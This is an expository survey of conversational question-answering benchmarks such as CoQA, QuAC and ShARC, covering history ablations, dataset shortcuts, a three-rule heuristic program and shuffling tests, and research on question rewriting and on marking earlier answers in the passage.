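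Questions that leave words out, like "In what year?", are less common in QuAC. Anantha, Vakulenko and colleagues (2020), in *Open-Domain Question Answering Goes Conversational via Question Rewriting*, reused QuAC questions in their own dataset and found that most follow-ups only required working out what a word referred to. They had to instruct their annotators to write follow-ups that left something out.

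These counts measure how often a question's wording refers to something outside the question, but a system may be able to answer correctly without resolving the reference.

### What happens without the history

Both teams also ran history ablations. Reddy and colleagues tested people on the 300 one- or two-word CoQA questions described earlier, and ran the same ablation on their models with all questions. Their best model was based on DrQA, an existing program that picks the stretch of a passage most likely to answer a question. They added "yes" and "no" as possible answers and put the earlier turns in front of the current question.

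The baseline for QuAC was BiDAF++, a stronger program of a similar kind. It received the earlier answers as marks in the text, along with the number of the current turn, but not the earlier questions. In *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, Yatskar (2018) trained the same program on CoQA. Vakulenko and colleagues did a similar experiment on QuAC with BERT, a language model Google released in late 2018, and gave it the earlier questions without the answers.

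F1 by amount of history (model scores are on development data, or on test questions drawn from it):

| Turns shown | People, short CoQA questions | Augmented DrQA, CoQA | BiDAF++, CoQA | BiDAF++, QuAC | BERT, QuAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9 | 62.7 | 63.4 | 51.8 | 53.7 |
| Latest | 79.8 | 66.8 | – | 59.9 | 56.4 |
| Latest two | 85.3 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 60.6 | 56.7 |
| Latest three | – | – | 69.2 | 60.6 | 56.2 |
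| All | 86.4 | 64.5 | – | – | – |

Every program scored higher with some conversation history than with none, which supports the designers' claim that history matters. But without any history, the programs still reached 85% to 95% of their best scores, even though around 70% of CoQA questions and 44% of QuAC questions refer to earlier turns.

The human results look very different, partly because of the choice of questions. Reddy and colleagues picked very short ones because these were likely to depend on the history, and a question like "Where?" is hard to answer on its own. The models' scores cover all the questions, including the 30% that don't refer back and those where the reference hardly matters. Neither team tested people without the history on a random sample of questions, which would have shown how much of the whole dataset depends on it.

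Programs can often find the answer to a question without the earlier turns needed to understand it. Vakulenko and colleagues compared their program's answers to 5,571 QuAC questions given the original question alone and given a human rewrite. With an F1 of at least 50 counted as correct, the program got 3,069 right from the original question and 3,335 from the rewrite. Annotators had found it necessary to rewrite 2,640 of those 3,069 questions. The rewrite turned a wrong answer into a right one for 612 questions, about 11% of the total, and a right answer into a wrong one for 346.

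Vakulenko and colleagues observe that the program tends to return an answer even to an ambiguous question. That answer may often be right because a short text offers few plausible candidates. For example, a section on Cézanne's early years probably has only one sentence about when he started painting. About a fifth of the questions also have no answer in the text, and the program can correctly respond "no answer" to these without working out who "he" is.

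Replacing pronouns with the names they stood for gave about half the improvement of a human rewrite. A version of the program with extra training on ordinary question answering scored 55.0 with the bare question, 57.6 when a tool replaced the pronouns, and 60.5 with the human rewrite.

For *CoQAR* (Brabant, Lecorvé and Rojas-Barahona, 2022), two professional annotators rewrote 53,000 CoQA questions to stand alone, which increased their average length from 5.5 to 8.8 words. A model trained on the original questions and the conversation had an F1 of 68.1, against 63.3 for one trained on the rewrites alone. If the conversation only served to clarify the question, a good rewrite should have been just as useful. The annotators were told to paraphrase, which may have made the questions harder to match with the text. The conversation may also help in other ways, such as by giving a hint about where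 in the passage to look. A model trained only on SQuAD, which has no conversations, did better with the rewrites (42.2) than with the conversation (35.9).

All these programs read less well than people, and many of their errors had nothing to do with history. Even with the human rewrites, Vakulenko and colleagues' program failed on about 40% of questions. Reading improved quickly. The best F1 on CoQA rose from 65.4 at the dataset's release in August 2018 to 82.8 the following January, and Stanford NLP's leaderboard shows 90.7 by September 2019, above the human score of 88.8. The 2018 ablations therefore show how much history helped the programs of that time, and a better reader could gain more or less from it.

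### How far back the questions reach

On the short CoQA questions, showing people the latest turn recovered 90% of the performance they had lost without history, and showing them two turns recovered 98%. Reddy and colleagues concluded that most questions depend on at most the last two turns. For example, the last question in the conversation about anthropological societies, "Was it an evolutionist organization?", refers to the American association, which the questioner had named two turns before. The turn in between contains only the question "In what year?" and the answer "1902".

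This sample favours omissions, which may not refer as far back as pronouns do. In the hand-sorted sample, people scored slightly higher on questions with an implicit reference (88.7) than on those with an explicit one (87.1). That fits this idea, but with only 150 questions the difference could easily be chance.

The model results are consistent with this. Augmented DrQA lost 2.7 points when given the whole conversation instead of the last two turns, and BiDAF++ gained nothing on QuAC from a third turn. However, one of the weaker CoQA models did best with the full history, and BiDAF++ gained 1.6 points on CoQA from a third turn. A model that does not improve with more history may also just be bad at using it. *A Simple but Effective Method to Incorporate Multi-turn Context with BERT* (2019) suggests that on QuAC, where the topic changes often, older turns may be unrelated to the question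 and lower the score.

Yatskar, one of QuAC's designers, took 50 texts from each dataset's development set and sorted the questions, 722 in CoQA and 302 in QuAC, by their role in the conversation. A drill-down question asks for more detail on the current topic. For example, after learning what the Sherpas call Mount Everest, the questioner asks whether it is a holy site for them.

| | CoQA | QuAC |
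|---|---|---|
| Drill-down | 72.0% | 55.3% |
| Shift to another topic | 21.6% | 35.4% |
| Return to an earlier topic | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| Request for a definition | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Clarification of an earlier question | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Sentences of the text that the conversation covers | 63.3% | 28.4% |

CoQA's questioners work through the passage and ask about most of it, while QuAC's students jump between topics and see less than a third of it. Conversations in both datasets rarely return to an earlier topic. About 21 questions in the CoQA sample and 17 in the QuAC sample do so, and some of those probably name the topic again, so answering them would not require remembering distant turns. The samples are small and one person sorted the questions, but the rates would have to be several times higher for long-range dependence to be common.

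Yatskar also tested whether training on one dataset helps with the other. A program trained only on CoQA scored 31.2 on QuAC, about half the 60.6 of one trained on QuAC. Preliminary training on CoQA raised the QuAC score to 63.3, but SQuAD 2.0, a later version of SQuAD with stand-alone questions, was nearly as good, at 62.6. For CoQA, preliminary training on SQuAD 2.0 (69.2) was better than on QuAC (68.0). The programs therefore carried over mostly general reading skill, with little sign of a separate ability to follow conversations.

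So a system that kept only the last two turns would do almost as well on either dataset. The clearest exceptions are questions like "In what other ways did he change?", which made up 11 of the 100 questions that Choi and colleagues sampled from QuAC. To answer them properly, a system needs a record of everything the teacher has already said on the subject, which is a simple form of dialogue state. Even so, the relevant answer is often in the previous turn, as it is in the Daffy Duck dialogue.

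## Shortcuts found in ShARC (2019 to 2020)

In ShARC, a system can often give the correct response without working out which of a rule's conditions the user has met. Verma and colleagues at IBM Research found four patterns in the data that make this possible. Their three-rule program, which relies on these patterns, scored only a few points below the neural networks of 2019. They published a first version of the work in 2019 and a final version with different experiments in 2020.

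### Four patterns

When the correct output is Yes or No, it matches the user's reply to the latest follow-up question in 74.6% of cases. This follows from how the decision trees work. If all the conditions are necessary, the conversation stops at the first "no" or, if there isn't one, ends with a "yes". If any one condition is enough, it stops at the first "yes". Some exceptions come from negative rules. For example, someone who asks "Am I subject to Self-Employment Tax?" and confirms that they have an employer should get the answer No. Others come from scenarios. If the history shows only that a woman is an employee, and the scenario shows that she never gave her employer notice, the last reply is "yes" but she doesn't qualify for maternity leave.

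In the 2019 version, the team trained a BERT-based model whose yes/no answers matched the last reply 84% of the time. If the team calculated both percentages the same way, the model repeated the last reply more often than it should have.

**Follow-up questions become rarer as the conversation goes on.** A rule has a limited number of conditions, so each question leaves fewer to ask about. The effect is large because ShARC's trees are small. When there is no scenario, the correct first response to a relevant question is always a follow-up question. Of the 3,214 later nodes in the trees, only 659 (21%) are follow-up questions.

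**Follow-up questions usually go through the rule from top to bottom.** Verma and colleagues took the instances whose correct output is a follow-up question about a bullet point, and matched each question with the bullet point that shared the longest run of text with it. In 62.8% of cases, the question was about the first bullet point that the history had not covered. The true share may be higher, because the calculation ignores the scenario. If the scenario has already settled the first bullet point, a question about the second one follows the order but counts as an exception.

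The correct output is Irrelevant for 66.67% of instances with an empty history and an empty scenario, because Saeidi and colleagues paired each rule text with two mismatched questions and gave these pairs no history or scenario. Each rule has only one other instance with neither, the start of its dialogue tree, so two out of three are Irrelevant. Instances with a history or a scenario are never Irrelevant, so a system can catch every Irrelevant instance without reading any text, by checking whether both are empty.

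### A program with three rules

The program applies these patterns in order:

1. If the history and the scenario are both empty, answer Irrelevant.
2. Otherwise, if the rule text has a clause that the history has not covered, ask about the first one.
3. If there is no such clause, repeat the user's last reply as the final answer.

It never checks whether the question matches the rule, what the scenario says, or whether the conditions are alternatives. Its micro accuracy on the development set was 63.74%, and its macro accuracy was 71.25%. A 2025 comparison by Erwin and colleagues includes three neural systems from 2019. BERT-QA is a version of BERT for answering questions, E3 extracts the conditions from the rule text before deciding, and BiSon is a BERT-based text generator.

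| System | Micro accuracy | Macro accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three-rule program | 63.74% | 71.25% |
| BiSon | 66.0% | 70.8% |
| E3 | 68.0% | 73.4% |
| BERT-QA | 68.6% | 73.7% |

BERT-QA classifies about 110 more of the 2,270 instances correctly than the program does, and BiSon has a lower macro accuracy than the program. The program's macro accuracy is raised by the Irrelevant class, which its first rule gets entirely right. Its average accuracy on the other three classes is about 62%.

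The program was even better at writing questions. In the 2019 version of the paper, it had a BLEU score of 47.78 for sequences of up to four words, compared with 43.42 for E3. Researchers ranked systems on ShARC by BLEU multiplied by macro accuracy. On that combined score, the program got 34.04, ahead of E3 (31.54) and the team's new model, UrcaNet (32.81).

These scores show that a system could come close to the accuracy reached in 2019 without understanding the rule texts, though they don't prove that the neural networks used the same shortcuts.

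### A grant with three conditions

Suppose a council offers a home insulation grant to people who own their home, live in one built before 1930, and have a household income below £30,000. Applicants must meet all three conditions. If the adviser asks about them in order, the tree has seven nodes. Suppose also that in her scenario the user says only that she has just moved to the area, which doesn't show whether she meets any of the conditions.

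| Replies so far | Correct output | Program's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ask about ownership | Ask about ownership |
| No | No | Ask about the home's age |
| Yes | Ask about the home's age | Ask about the home's age |
| Yes, No | No | Ask about income |
| Yes, Yes | Ask about income | Ask about income |
| Yes, Yes, No | No | No |
| Yes, Yes, Yes | Yes | Yes |

The program is right on five of the seven nodes. It is wrong on the other two because it keeps asking follow-up questions after a "no" that already determines the answer. Without the scenario, it would also get the first node wrong by answering Irrelevant.

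The program does better on shorter rules. When the scenario settles none of the conditions, it gets four of five nodes right for a rule with two necessary conditions and all three nodes right for a rule with one. Most of ShARC's trees are too short for the program to make many mistakes.

With a small improvement, the program gets every case of this rule right. It needs the connective ("and" or "or"), the number of questions the adviser has asked, and the last reply. For an "and" rule, a last reply of "no" means the answer is No. A last reply of "yes" means the answer is Yes if the adviser has asked all three questions; otherwise the program should ask the next one. For an "or" rule, a last reply of "yes" means Yes, and a last reply of "no" means No if the adviser has asked all three questions; otherwise the program should ask the next one. The heuristic that Saeidi and colleagues wrote in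 2018 already used the connective and the last reply, which helps explain why it did so well.

The structure of the trees supports a stronger conclusion than Verma and colleagues draw. On a rule that uses only "and", a conversation reaches the third question only if the first two replies were "yes". So "two questions asked, last reply yes" describes the same dialogue state as "owner: yes; built before 1930: yes; income: open". No test on such instances can distinguish a system that records the status of each condition from one that counts questions and remembers the last reply, because both would always give the same response.

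This stops being true when a rule mixes "and" with "or", as 18% of the rules in Saeidi and colleagues' sample of 100 do. Suppose the council changes the rule so that people qualify if they own a home built before 1930 or receive a disability benefit. A user who owns a newer home has replied "yes" to owning a home and "no" to its being built before 1930, so the adviser should now ask about the benefit. The adviser asks a user who doesn't own a home about the benefit straight away, and if she says "no" again, the answer is No. In both cases the adviser has asked two questions and the last reply was "no", but the correct responses differ.

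Even here, a system doesn't need the whole history, because if the last question was about the benefit, nothing is left to ask. The same is true of any rule in which each condition appears once and the adviser asks about them in order, skipping any that no longer matter. A system would need to remember earlier replies for a rule such as "you must meet at least two of these three conditions". After "yes" to the second question, the answer is Yes if the first reply was also "yes", but if it was "no", the adviser has to ask the third question.

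Scenarios also make counting turns less useful. If the user's scenario shows that she owns her home, the history leaves out that question, so the number of turns no longer shows which conditions are open. A system that counts turns would have to infer from the scenario that one condition is settled, which was difficult for many ShARC systems. Most instances have a scenario, though not always a relevant one.

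### Shuffling the history

To test whether the neural systems depended on the order of the turns, Verma and colleagues made a version of the data called History-Shuffled. For each instance with more than one question in its history, they reordered the questions with a probability of one half, keeping each question with its reply. In the grant example, "owner: yes; built before 1930: yes; low income: no" might become "low income: no; owner: yes; built before 1930: yes". The correct answer is still No, but a system that repeats the last reply now answers Yes.

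According to the paper's tables, the systems' micro accuracy fell by 4.1 to 5.3 points on the shuffled development set. (The average drops in its text do not match the tables.) Shuffling changed only 468 of the 2,270 instances, and a system's responses to the other 1,802 should have stayed the same. The drop amounts to about 93 to 120 fewer correct responses, so accuracy on the 468 shuffled instances fell by about 20 to 26 points.

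So the systems relied on order to some extent, but they might have used it in a way that suits ordinary conversations. An adviser who has just learned that the user's income is too high would not go on to ask when her home was built, but a shuffled dialogue can contain that sequence. The models had seen no such conversations in training, and a model can fail on unfamiliar input without relying on a particular shortcut.

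However, the rule's logic does not depend on the order of the replies. A person reading the shuffled conversation might find it odd but would still know the answer is No. Reordering is therefore a fair test of whether a system applies the rule, though it is a poor guide to how the system would perform with real users.

### ShARC-Mod

The team's second modified dataset, ShARC-Mod, targets more of the patterns. If an instance has a history, a program randomly shuffles the history, the clauses of the rule text, both or neither. If the answer is Irrelevant, the program either leaves the instance unchanged or adds a random scenario. It does not change instances with no history whose correct output is a follow-up question, because any question about the rule makes sense at that point.

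| Change | Training instances | Development instances |
|---|---|---|
| History shuffled | 3,287 | 340 |
| Rule text shuffled | 3,202 | 316 |
| Both shuffled | 2,903 | 323 |
| Random scenario added | 596 | 66 |
| Total changed | 9,988 of 21,890 | 1,045 of 2,270 |

Shuffling the rule text makes the data harder for a system that relies on counting earlier questions. If only the history is shuffled, the system can still treat the first two clauses as covered after two questions and move to the third. If the clauses are shuffled too, it has to match each question to its clause.

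Some of the patterns survive. None of the changes adds or removes a turn, so follow-up questions are still rarer in longer conversations. Irrelevant instances still never have a history, but guessing Irrelevant for development instances with no history and no scenario is now right only about 51% of the time, down from 67%. On a pure "and" rule, a system can still get the decision right from the number of questions the adviser has asked and whether any reply was "no".

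### Problems with the BLEU score

Verma and colleagues also found a problem with how ShARC scores follow-up questions. The official BLEU score covers only the instances where both the reference and the system's output are follow-up questions, so if a system answers Yes when it should have asked a question, it loses accuracy but its BLEU score doesn't change. If ten instances call for a question, and a system asks two that match the references exactly and wrongly answers the other eight, its BLEU score is 100.

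BiSon's score fell from 54.06 to 14.25 under a corrected version of the metric. The size of the drop suggests that BiSon often answered when it should have asked a question. The original score accurately measured the wording of the questions BiSon did ask, but readers could easily mistake it for a measure of how well it asked questions in general.

A separate problem is that each instance has only one reference question, even if several would be equally good. One rule lists four kinds of goods that a seller can supply to charities without charging VAT: equipment for making talking books, lifeboats, medicine and resuscitation training models. The user asks, "Can I apply zero VAT to this item?", and the only background given is that he used to work for the company and quit last month. An adviser could start with any of the four, but the reference question is about talking books, the first on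 the list. The scoring therefore penalises a system that asks about lifeboats and favours one that always takes the first clause. *Reasoning over Logically Interacted Conditions for Question Answering* (2022) also notes that ShARC annotates only one follow-up question when several conditions are open.

Verma and colleagues wrote a program that generates the missing references from the other clauses. It added references to 183 development instances, 96 of which had an empty history. The team checked a tenth of the new questions by hand and found them all correct in meaning, though a few had tense errors. The added references matter more for ShARC-Mod than for the original data. The clauses in ShARC-Mod are shuffled, so the reference question may be about any open clause, and a system cannot tell which.

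### Are the patterns a flaw?

Three of the four patterns would also occur in real conversations. A good adviser stops asking when the answer is clear, so the last reply often determines the answer. She also runs out of questions eventually, and she probably reads the rule from the top. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the patterns are what one would expect in the real world. It is not a mistake for a system to use them, and ShARC would be less realistic without them.

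The Irrelevant pattern is different because it comes only from how Saeidi and colleagues made the mismatched pairs. Real people can describe their circumstances at length and then ask about something the rule doesn't cover, and a system that had learned this pattern would never tell them that the rule doesn't apply.

A high score on a realistic benchmark also isn't necessarily evidence of reasoning. Even if the last reply usually decides real cases, a model that relies on it can give users wrong advice in the rest, and an average over all cases hides those errors.

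A better objection is that accuracy tends to fall whenever the test data differ from the training data, so a drop after shuffling doesn't show what a model is able to learn. The 2019 experiments help here because they used new training data as well. The team enlarged the training set to 31,506 instances, with shuffled histories and with Irrelevant instances that had scenarios. They then compared four systems on the original and the augmented development data:

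| System | Micro accuracy, original | Micro accuracy, augmented | Macro accuracy, original | Macro accuracy, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-rule program | 63.74% | 45.87% | 71.25% | 44.09% |
| E3 | 66.08% | 67.31% | 72.65% | 68.16% |
| BERT with a question generator | 68.37% | 69.08% | 73.68% | 70.79% |
| UrcaNet | 65.90% | 69.98% | 71.72% | 71.49% |

The program lost 18 points of micro accuracy, as expected, since it was written to use the patterns. Its fall confirms that the changes removed much of what it relied on. The neural networks' micro accuracy rose slightly, though E3 and the BERT model lost three to five points of macro accuracy. So the neural networks could learn something other than the program's rules when those rules worked less well, and their dependence on order came partly from the original training data.

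Verma and colleagues drew a harsher conclusion about E3 because its combined score fell from 31.54 to 24.97. About two thirds of that drop comes from BLEU, which measures the wording of questions. The micro accuracy is not conclusive either, because the Irrelevant class makes up 22% of the augmented training data, up from 6%, and a question paired with a randomly chosen rule may be easy to recognise.

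The team also submitted three versions of UrcaNet to the official leaderboard, whose test set was secret at the time. The best was a simplified version whose input marked which parts of the rule text earlier follow-up questions had covered, and at which turn, but left out the user's replies. The team took this as a sign that models can do well on the test set by using shortcuts. However, the conditions the adviser has already asked about are a legitimate part of the dialogue state, so the result could reflect either shortcuts or state tracking. The full model did better on the secret test set when trained on the augmented data than on the original. This is mild evidence that a model learns something useful from data with fewer shortcuts, even for a test that still contains them.

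### What happened to ShARC-Mod

Researchers have cited the criticism but seem to have made little use of the modified data. *Explicit Alignment and Many-to-many Entailment Based Reasoning for Conversational Machine Reading* (2023) still reports results on the original dataset with the original measures. Erwin and colleagues also used the original dataset in 2025, while warning that the patterns can inflate the scores of trained models. They argue that their own system is partly protected because the language model that breaks down the rules was not trained on ShARC. The component that reads the scenarios was, but the three patterns that concern the history and the order of clauses don't involve scenarios. Xiao and Cai also used the original release for their 2026 audit of ShARC.

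The modified data are still available but poorly documented. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for SharcModified* correctly explains why the dataset exists and names its two versions. However, its example, a question about the medical term for webbed toes, comes from QED, a dataset of stand-alone questions. The citation is also for QED, and the card lists 7,638 training instances, but ShARC-Mod has 21,890.

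## What CoQA and QuAC models take from the conversation history (2019 to 2023)

Programs first passed the human score on CoQA about seven months after its release, when a Microsoft system scored 89.4 against 88.8 on Reddy and colleagues' leaderboard on 29 March 2019. It beat people by about half a point both on the kinds of text in the training data and on the two kinds absent from it. That September, Ju, Zhao and colleagues (2019) reported 90.4 for a single model in *Technical report on Conversational Question Answering*, and a combination of several models from the same team set the record of 90.7.

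QuAC was harder than CoQA. The best score on Choi and colleagues' leaderboard rose from 60.1 in August 2018 to 74.0 in November 2019, then more slowly to 76.3 by August 2022, well below the human score of 81.1. The 2022 system matched people on every question in 17.9% of conversations, compared with 4.0% for the 2018 baseline.

Scores like these can rise because models follow conversations better or just because they read better, and the teams with the top CoQA scores worked mostly on reading. Microsoft's *Machine Reading Systems Are Becoming More Conversational* describes training a model on related reading tasks before training it on CoQA. The techniques that Ju and colleagues list, such as teaching the model to tag the text that supports an answer, are not specific to conversation either.

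The way to separate the two is to train the same model with and without the history. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *BERT with History Answer Embedding for Conversational Question Answering*, did this with BERT, and Chiang, Ye and Chen (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Content Understanding in Conversational Question Answering*, with FlowQA, a model designed for conversations. Gekhman and colleagues, in *On the Robustness of Dialogue History Representation in Conversational Question Answering* (2022), used Longformer, a language model that accepts long inputs. The table adds the 2018 baseline and gives F1 on QuAC's development set:

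| Model | Without history | With history | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF++ (2018) | 51.8 | 60.6 | 8.8 |
| BERT (2019) | 54.4 | 63.1 | 8.7 |
| FlowQA (2020 test) | 54.1 | 64.4 | 10.3 |
| Longformer, medium-sized (2022) | 60.4 | 70.2 | 9.8 |
| Longformer, large (2022) | 65.6 | 74.7 | 9.1 |

Most of the progress on QuAC came from better reading comprehension. Scores rose by about 14 points between the first row and the last, with or without the history, and the history added roughly nine or ten points throughout. By 2022, a model without the history outscored the 2018 baseline that had it. The later models may still have used the history somewhat better, since a point is harder to gain near the human score.

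### Where the earlier answers were

Like QuAC's 2018 baseline, many later models received the passage with the earlier answers marked in it. The marks show what those answers were and where they appeared.

Chiang and colleagues trained models that received only the positions of earlier answers, marked in the passage. They blanked out the words of those answers and withheld the earlier questions. QuAC's answers are often whole sentences, so a model can't infer the missing words from the surrounding text. The team also trained the same models with the full history, with the history but no position marks, and with no history. They trained each version three times and averaged the F1 scores. They added the marks to SDNet, a Microsoft model.

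| What the model received | FlowQA, QuAC | BERT, QuAC | FlowQA, CoQA | SDNet, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 64.4 | 63.6 | 76.9 | 76.4 |
| Only the positions of earlier answers | 62.4 | 62.2 | 71.5 | 74.0 |
| History without the marks | 59.3 | 58.0 | 76.8 | 75.7 |
| No history | 54.1 | 55.3 | 63.4 | 68.3 |

The whole conversation history raised FlowQA's score on QuAC by 10.3 points, and the positions of earlier answers in the passage raised it by 8.3 on their own. For BERT, the gains were 8.3 and 6.9 points. A model given these positions but no text from earlier turns could therefore outscore the 2018 baseline, which received the earlier answers.

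Without the marks, FlowQA still gained 5.2 points from the history, so the words of the conversation can add more than the remaining two points. This gain and the gain from the marks total more than 10.3 points, so they overlap, and a model can learn much of the same thing from either source.

On CoQA, positions alone gave FlowQA 8.1 of 13.5 points, but the history without the position marks gave it 13.4, so the marks added almost nothing to what the model could learn from the words. The 8.1 may also overstate the effect of position, because CoQA's answers are short and a model can sometimes guess a missing word or two from the rest of the sentence.

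Chiang and colleagues also trained models on the full input and removed information only during testing. Without the marks, FlowQA fell to 48.1 on QuAC, below the version trained without any history, but its CoQA score was almost unchanged at 76.7. When the team instead blanked out the words of the earlier answers, BERT fell from 63.6 to 52.6 on QuAC. Most of that drop probably came from giving BERT a kind of input that was absent from its training, rather than from BERT's reliance on those words, since a BERT model trained on blanked passages scored 62.2.

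### The repeat attack

Chiang and colleagues tested how much models relied on successive answers being close together in the passage. They copied a sentence and put the copy between one answer and the next, which moves the answers apart without changing the passage's meaning.

In a QuAC dialogue about the actor Gary Oldman, the student asks about his comeback role, and the teacher selects the sentence saying that he returned to prominence in 2004 as Sirius Black in the Harry Potter films. The student then asks whether there are any other interesting aspects, and the teacher selects the start of the next sentence, about his part in *Batman Begins*. For this second question, FlowQA and BERT both chose nearly the same words as the teacher, for an F1 of 83. When researchers repeated the Harry Potter sentence in the passage, both models chose the copy, which gave the previous answer again word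 for word, and their F1 fell to about 20.

| Model | Original passages | With the attack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowQA, QuAC | 64.4 | 53.3 | 11.1 |
| BERT, QuAC | 63.6 | 55.3 | 8.3 |
| FlowQA without the marks, QuAC | 59.3 | 56.9 | 2.4 |
| BERT without the marks, QuAC | 58.0 | 56.5 | 1.5 |
| FlowQA, CoQA | 76.9 | 72.0 | 4.9 |
| SDNet, CoQA | 76.4 | 71.8 | 4.6 |
| FlowQA without the marks, CoQA | 76.8 | 72.4 | 4.4 |
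| SDNet without the marks, CoQA | 75.7 | 70.9 | 4.8 |

On QuAC, the attack removed the entire benefit of the history, with both models scoring about as well as the versions trained without it. The unusual repetition in the passages could itself lower scores, but the models without the marks lost only about two points on the same passages.

The models lost about twice as many points on questions that follow up on the previous one, where the conversation should matter most. FlowQA lost 14.6 points on these questions and 7.2 on the rest, while BERT lost 11.0 and 5.5.

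### Why it pays to look near the last answer

A model can often answer QuAC's requests for more, like "Anything else?", without keeping a record of the earlier answers, even though these requests call for information not yet given. Articles tend to keep similar information together, so a model can answer by choosing the sentence after the last answer, which is often both new and relevant.

Pronouns are a weak test for a similar reason. Most QuAC sections have one main character, and "he" usually means that person throughout. Chiang and colleagues point out that a model can therefore look near the last answer without working out who "he" is.

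Looking for the next answer just after the last one may be reasonable, since people also ask about things in the order they learn of them. But Chiang and colleagues suspect that QuAC exaggerates this pattern. The workers asking questions had an incentive to produce long conversations with few unanswerable questions, which may have led them to stay close to what the teacher had just said. It is unknown whether real users do the same.

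The evidence on CoQA is weaker. The attack lowered every CoQA model's score by between four and five points, with or without the marks, and the drop was about the same whether the answers had been close together or far apart, which reliance on position can't explain.

Chiang and colleagues suspected that CoQA's short answers made position less useful, because a model can often find a two-word answer in a single sentence, wherever it appears. They shuffled the sentences of each passage, which left one story ending with "Once upon a time". FlowQA without the position marks fell from 76.8 to 71.7, and SDNet from 75.7 to 70.1. Sentence order therefore matters little to a CoQA score. The models may still have needed the conversation to work out who "she" was, and the team left open how well the models understood it.

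### Rewriting the question

Another line of work treats dependence on history as mostly a matter of wording. On this view, "Where?" is an abbreviation, and once someone has written it out in full, the earlier turns add nothing more. Elgohary and colleagues built CANARD, a set of rewritten QuAC questions, on this idea, so each rewrite must have the same answer as the original question. In a conversation about the American football coach Ara Parseghian, the student asks when he won his first title, and the answer is 1966. The next question, "what was their record for that year?", becomes "what was Ara Parseghian's record for 1966?", which a reader can understand without the earlier turn.

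Brabant and colleagues' CoQAR does the same for CoQA. Anantha and colleagues' QReCC also requires the system to search a large collection of web pages for the answer. The version of QReCC for a 2021 contest has about 81,000 questions, each with a human rewrite, in 14,000 conversations.

A working system has to rewrite questions itself. Researchers usually train a language model on human rewrites, so that it can turn the latest question and the conversation before it into a stand-alone question. More recently, they have prompted a general language model to do this instead. One of the prompts in *Rewriting Conversational Utterances with Instructed Large Language Models* (2024) consists of an instruction and eight pairs of original and rewritten questions.

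*S2M* (2023) does the reverse, turning sets of stand-alone questions into conversations by replacing repeated nouns with pronouns and leaving out words. Questions made this way depend on earlier turns only through their wording, so they can't test whether a system keeps track of anything else.

Rewriting questions matters most when the system has to search. Raposo, Ribeiro and colleagues won the 2021 contest with a system that rewrote each question, looked for pages that shared its words, and composed an answer from them. In *Question rewriting?* (2022), they compared different inputs. The search score in the table is 100 if the right page always comes first and 50 if it always comes second.

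| Question given to the system | Search score | F1 of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Latest question only | 6.1 | 13.6 |
| Last seven questions, not rewritten | 14.5 | 15.5 |
| The system's own rewrite | 14.9 | 18.9 |
| Human rewrite | 38.5 | 30.2 |

A search engine can't find the right passage from "What were the circumstances?" alone, but a program that already has the passage may still find the answer. That probably explains why human rewrites of the questions more than doubled the search score here but made a much smaller difference in Vakulenko and colleagues' experiments on QuAC.

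The human rewrites also had an unfair advantage, because some contain facts missing from the conversation. In a conversation about the death of someone called Dunn, the system rewrote "What were the circumstances?" as "What were the circumstances of Dunn's death?" This scored 88.9 out of 100 for overlap with the human version, which used "Ryan Dunn's death", though no earlier turn mentioned the first name. The search returned a page about Michael Dunn, and the system answered that Dunn had died of a gunshot wound. Raposo and colleagues suggest that adding the date of death from the previous turn might have helped, but that turn gives the date as 1955. Ryan Dunn died in a Porsche 911 GT3, a model that did not exist until decades later, so the date would have pointed the search away from him.

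### What a rewrite leaves out

When the model is given the passage, rewriting the question to stand alone helps less than supplying the conversation history. Gekhman and colleagues compared several ways of using the history with the same Longformer model. On QuAC, it scored 60.4 with no history, 64.6 with questions rewritten by a language model trained on CANARD, and 65.8 with the transcript placed before the question. Combining the rewrite with the transcript gave 67.3, so each contained something useful that the model did not get from the other.

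Rewriting a question to stand alone loses the conversation's position in the passage. A stand-alone version of the question about Gary Oldman might be "Besides his return to prominence in the Harry Potter films, are there any other interesting aspects about this article?" This excludes the previous answer, but almost any other sentence in the passage could answer it. Only the position of the last answer points to the sentence the teacher chose next.

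A rewritten question can tell a system which earlier answers to exclude, but only if it includes all of them. In a conversation about the political scientist Norman Finkelstein, the teacher has already named two of his critics, Daniel Goldhagen and Peter Novick, when the student asks, "Did he have any other critics?" The human rewrite names both men, but the model's rewrite leaves out Goldhagen, so a system that relied on it could have repeated his name without contradicting the rewritten question.

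Gekhman and colleagues tried seven methods on this question, and only three named a new critic. One of those three chose a sentence in which the new critic, Alan Dershowitz, describes Novick's criticism, so it may have been right by luck. Another three methods named a journalist whom Finkelstein had accused, and one repeated Goldhagen. This is only one example, but it shows how such a question can test dialogue state when a model can't answer it just by reading on to the next sentence.

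Earlier answers also help with searching. *Open-Domain Conversational Question Answering with Historical Answers* (Fang, Hung and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of QuAC in which the system must first find the passage in Wikipedia. When the system searched with only the questions so far, the right passage was among the top five results 75.0% of the time. Adding the system's own earlier answers raised this to 77.9%, and adding the human annotators' answers raised it to 82.5%.

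In a conversation about the philosopher Roberto Mangabeira Unger, one answer included a warning about "three false assumptions", and the questioner then asked what they were. The system that wasn't given earlier answers replied with three weaknesses Unger had found in an economic theory, while the system given those answers found the right list.

### Marks in the passage and how well they transfer

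Some of the best results on QuAC came from marking earlier answers in the passage. Qu and colleagues did this by training BERT to recognise whether each word belonged to an earlier answer. Their model scored 63.1, compared with 62.0 when they instead put the earlier questions and answers before the current question. Adding only the earlier answers before the current question scored 61.8, so the earlier questions contributed almost nothing.

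Gekhman and colleagues developed a simpler method, MarCQAp, which inserts short symbols such as "<1>" into the text of the passage at the beginning and end of each earlier answer. The number tells the model how recent the answer is. They tested which parts of this design mattered, using a tenth of QuAC's training data:

| Input | F1 |
|---|---|
| No history | 52.9 |
| Symbols in random places | 53.8 |
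| Identical symbols around the earlier answers | 59.6 |
| Numbered symbols around the earlier answers | 61.3 |
| Numbered symbols and the full transcript | 61.5 |

Identical symbols gave a gain of 6.7 points, about 80% of the 8.4 points gained with numbered symbols. This share is close to what Chiang and colleagues found for positions, although here the model could also read the words between the symbols. The transcript added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The model seems to have used little from the conversation beyond which parts of the passage the teacher had already selected, and in what order.

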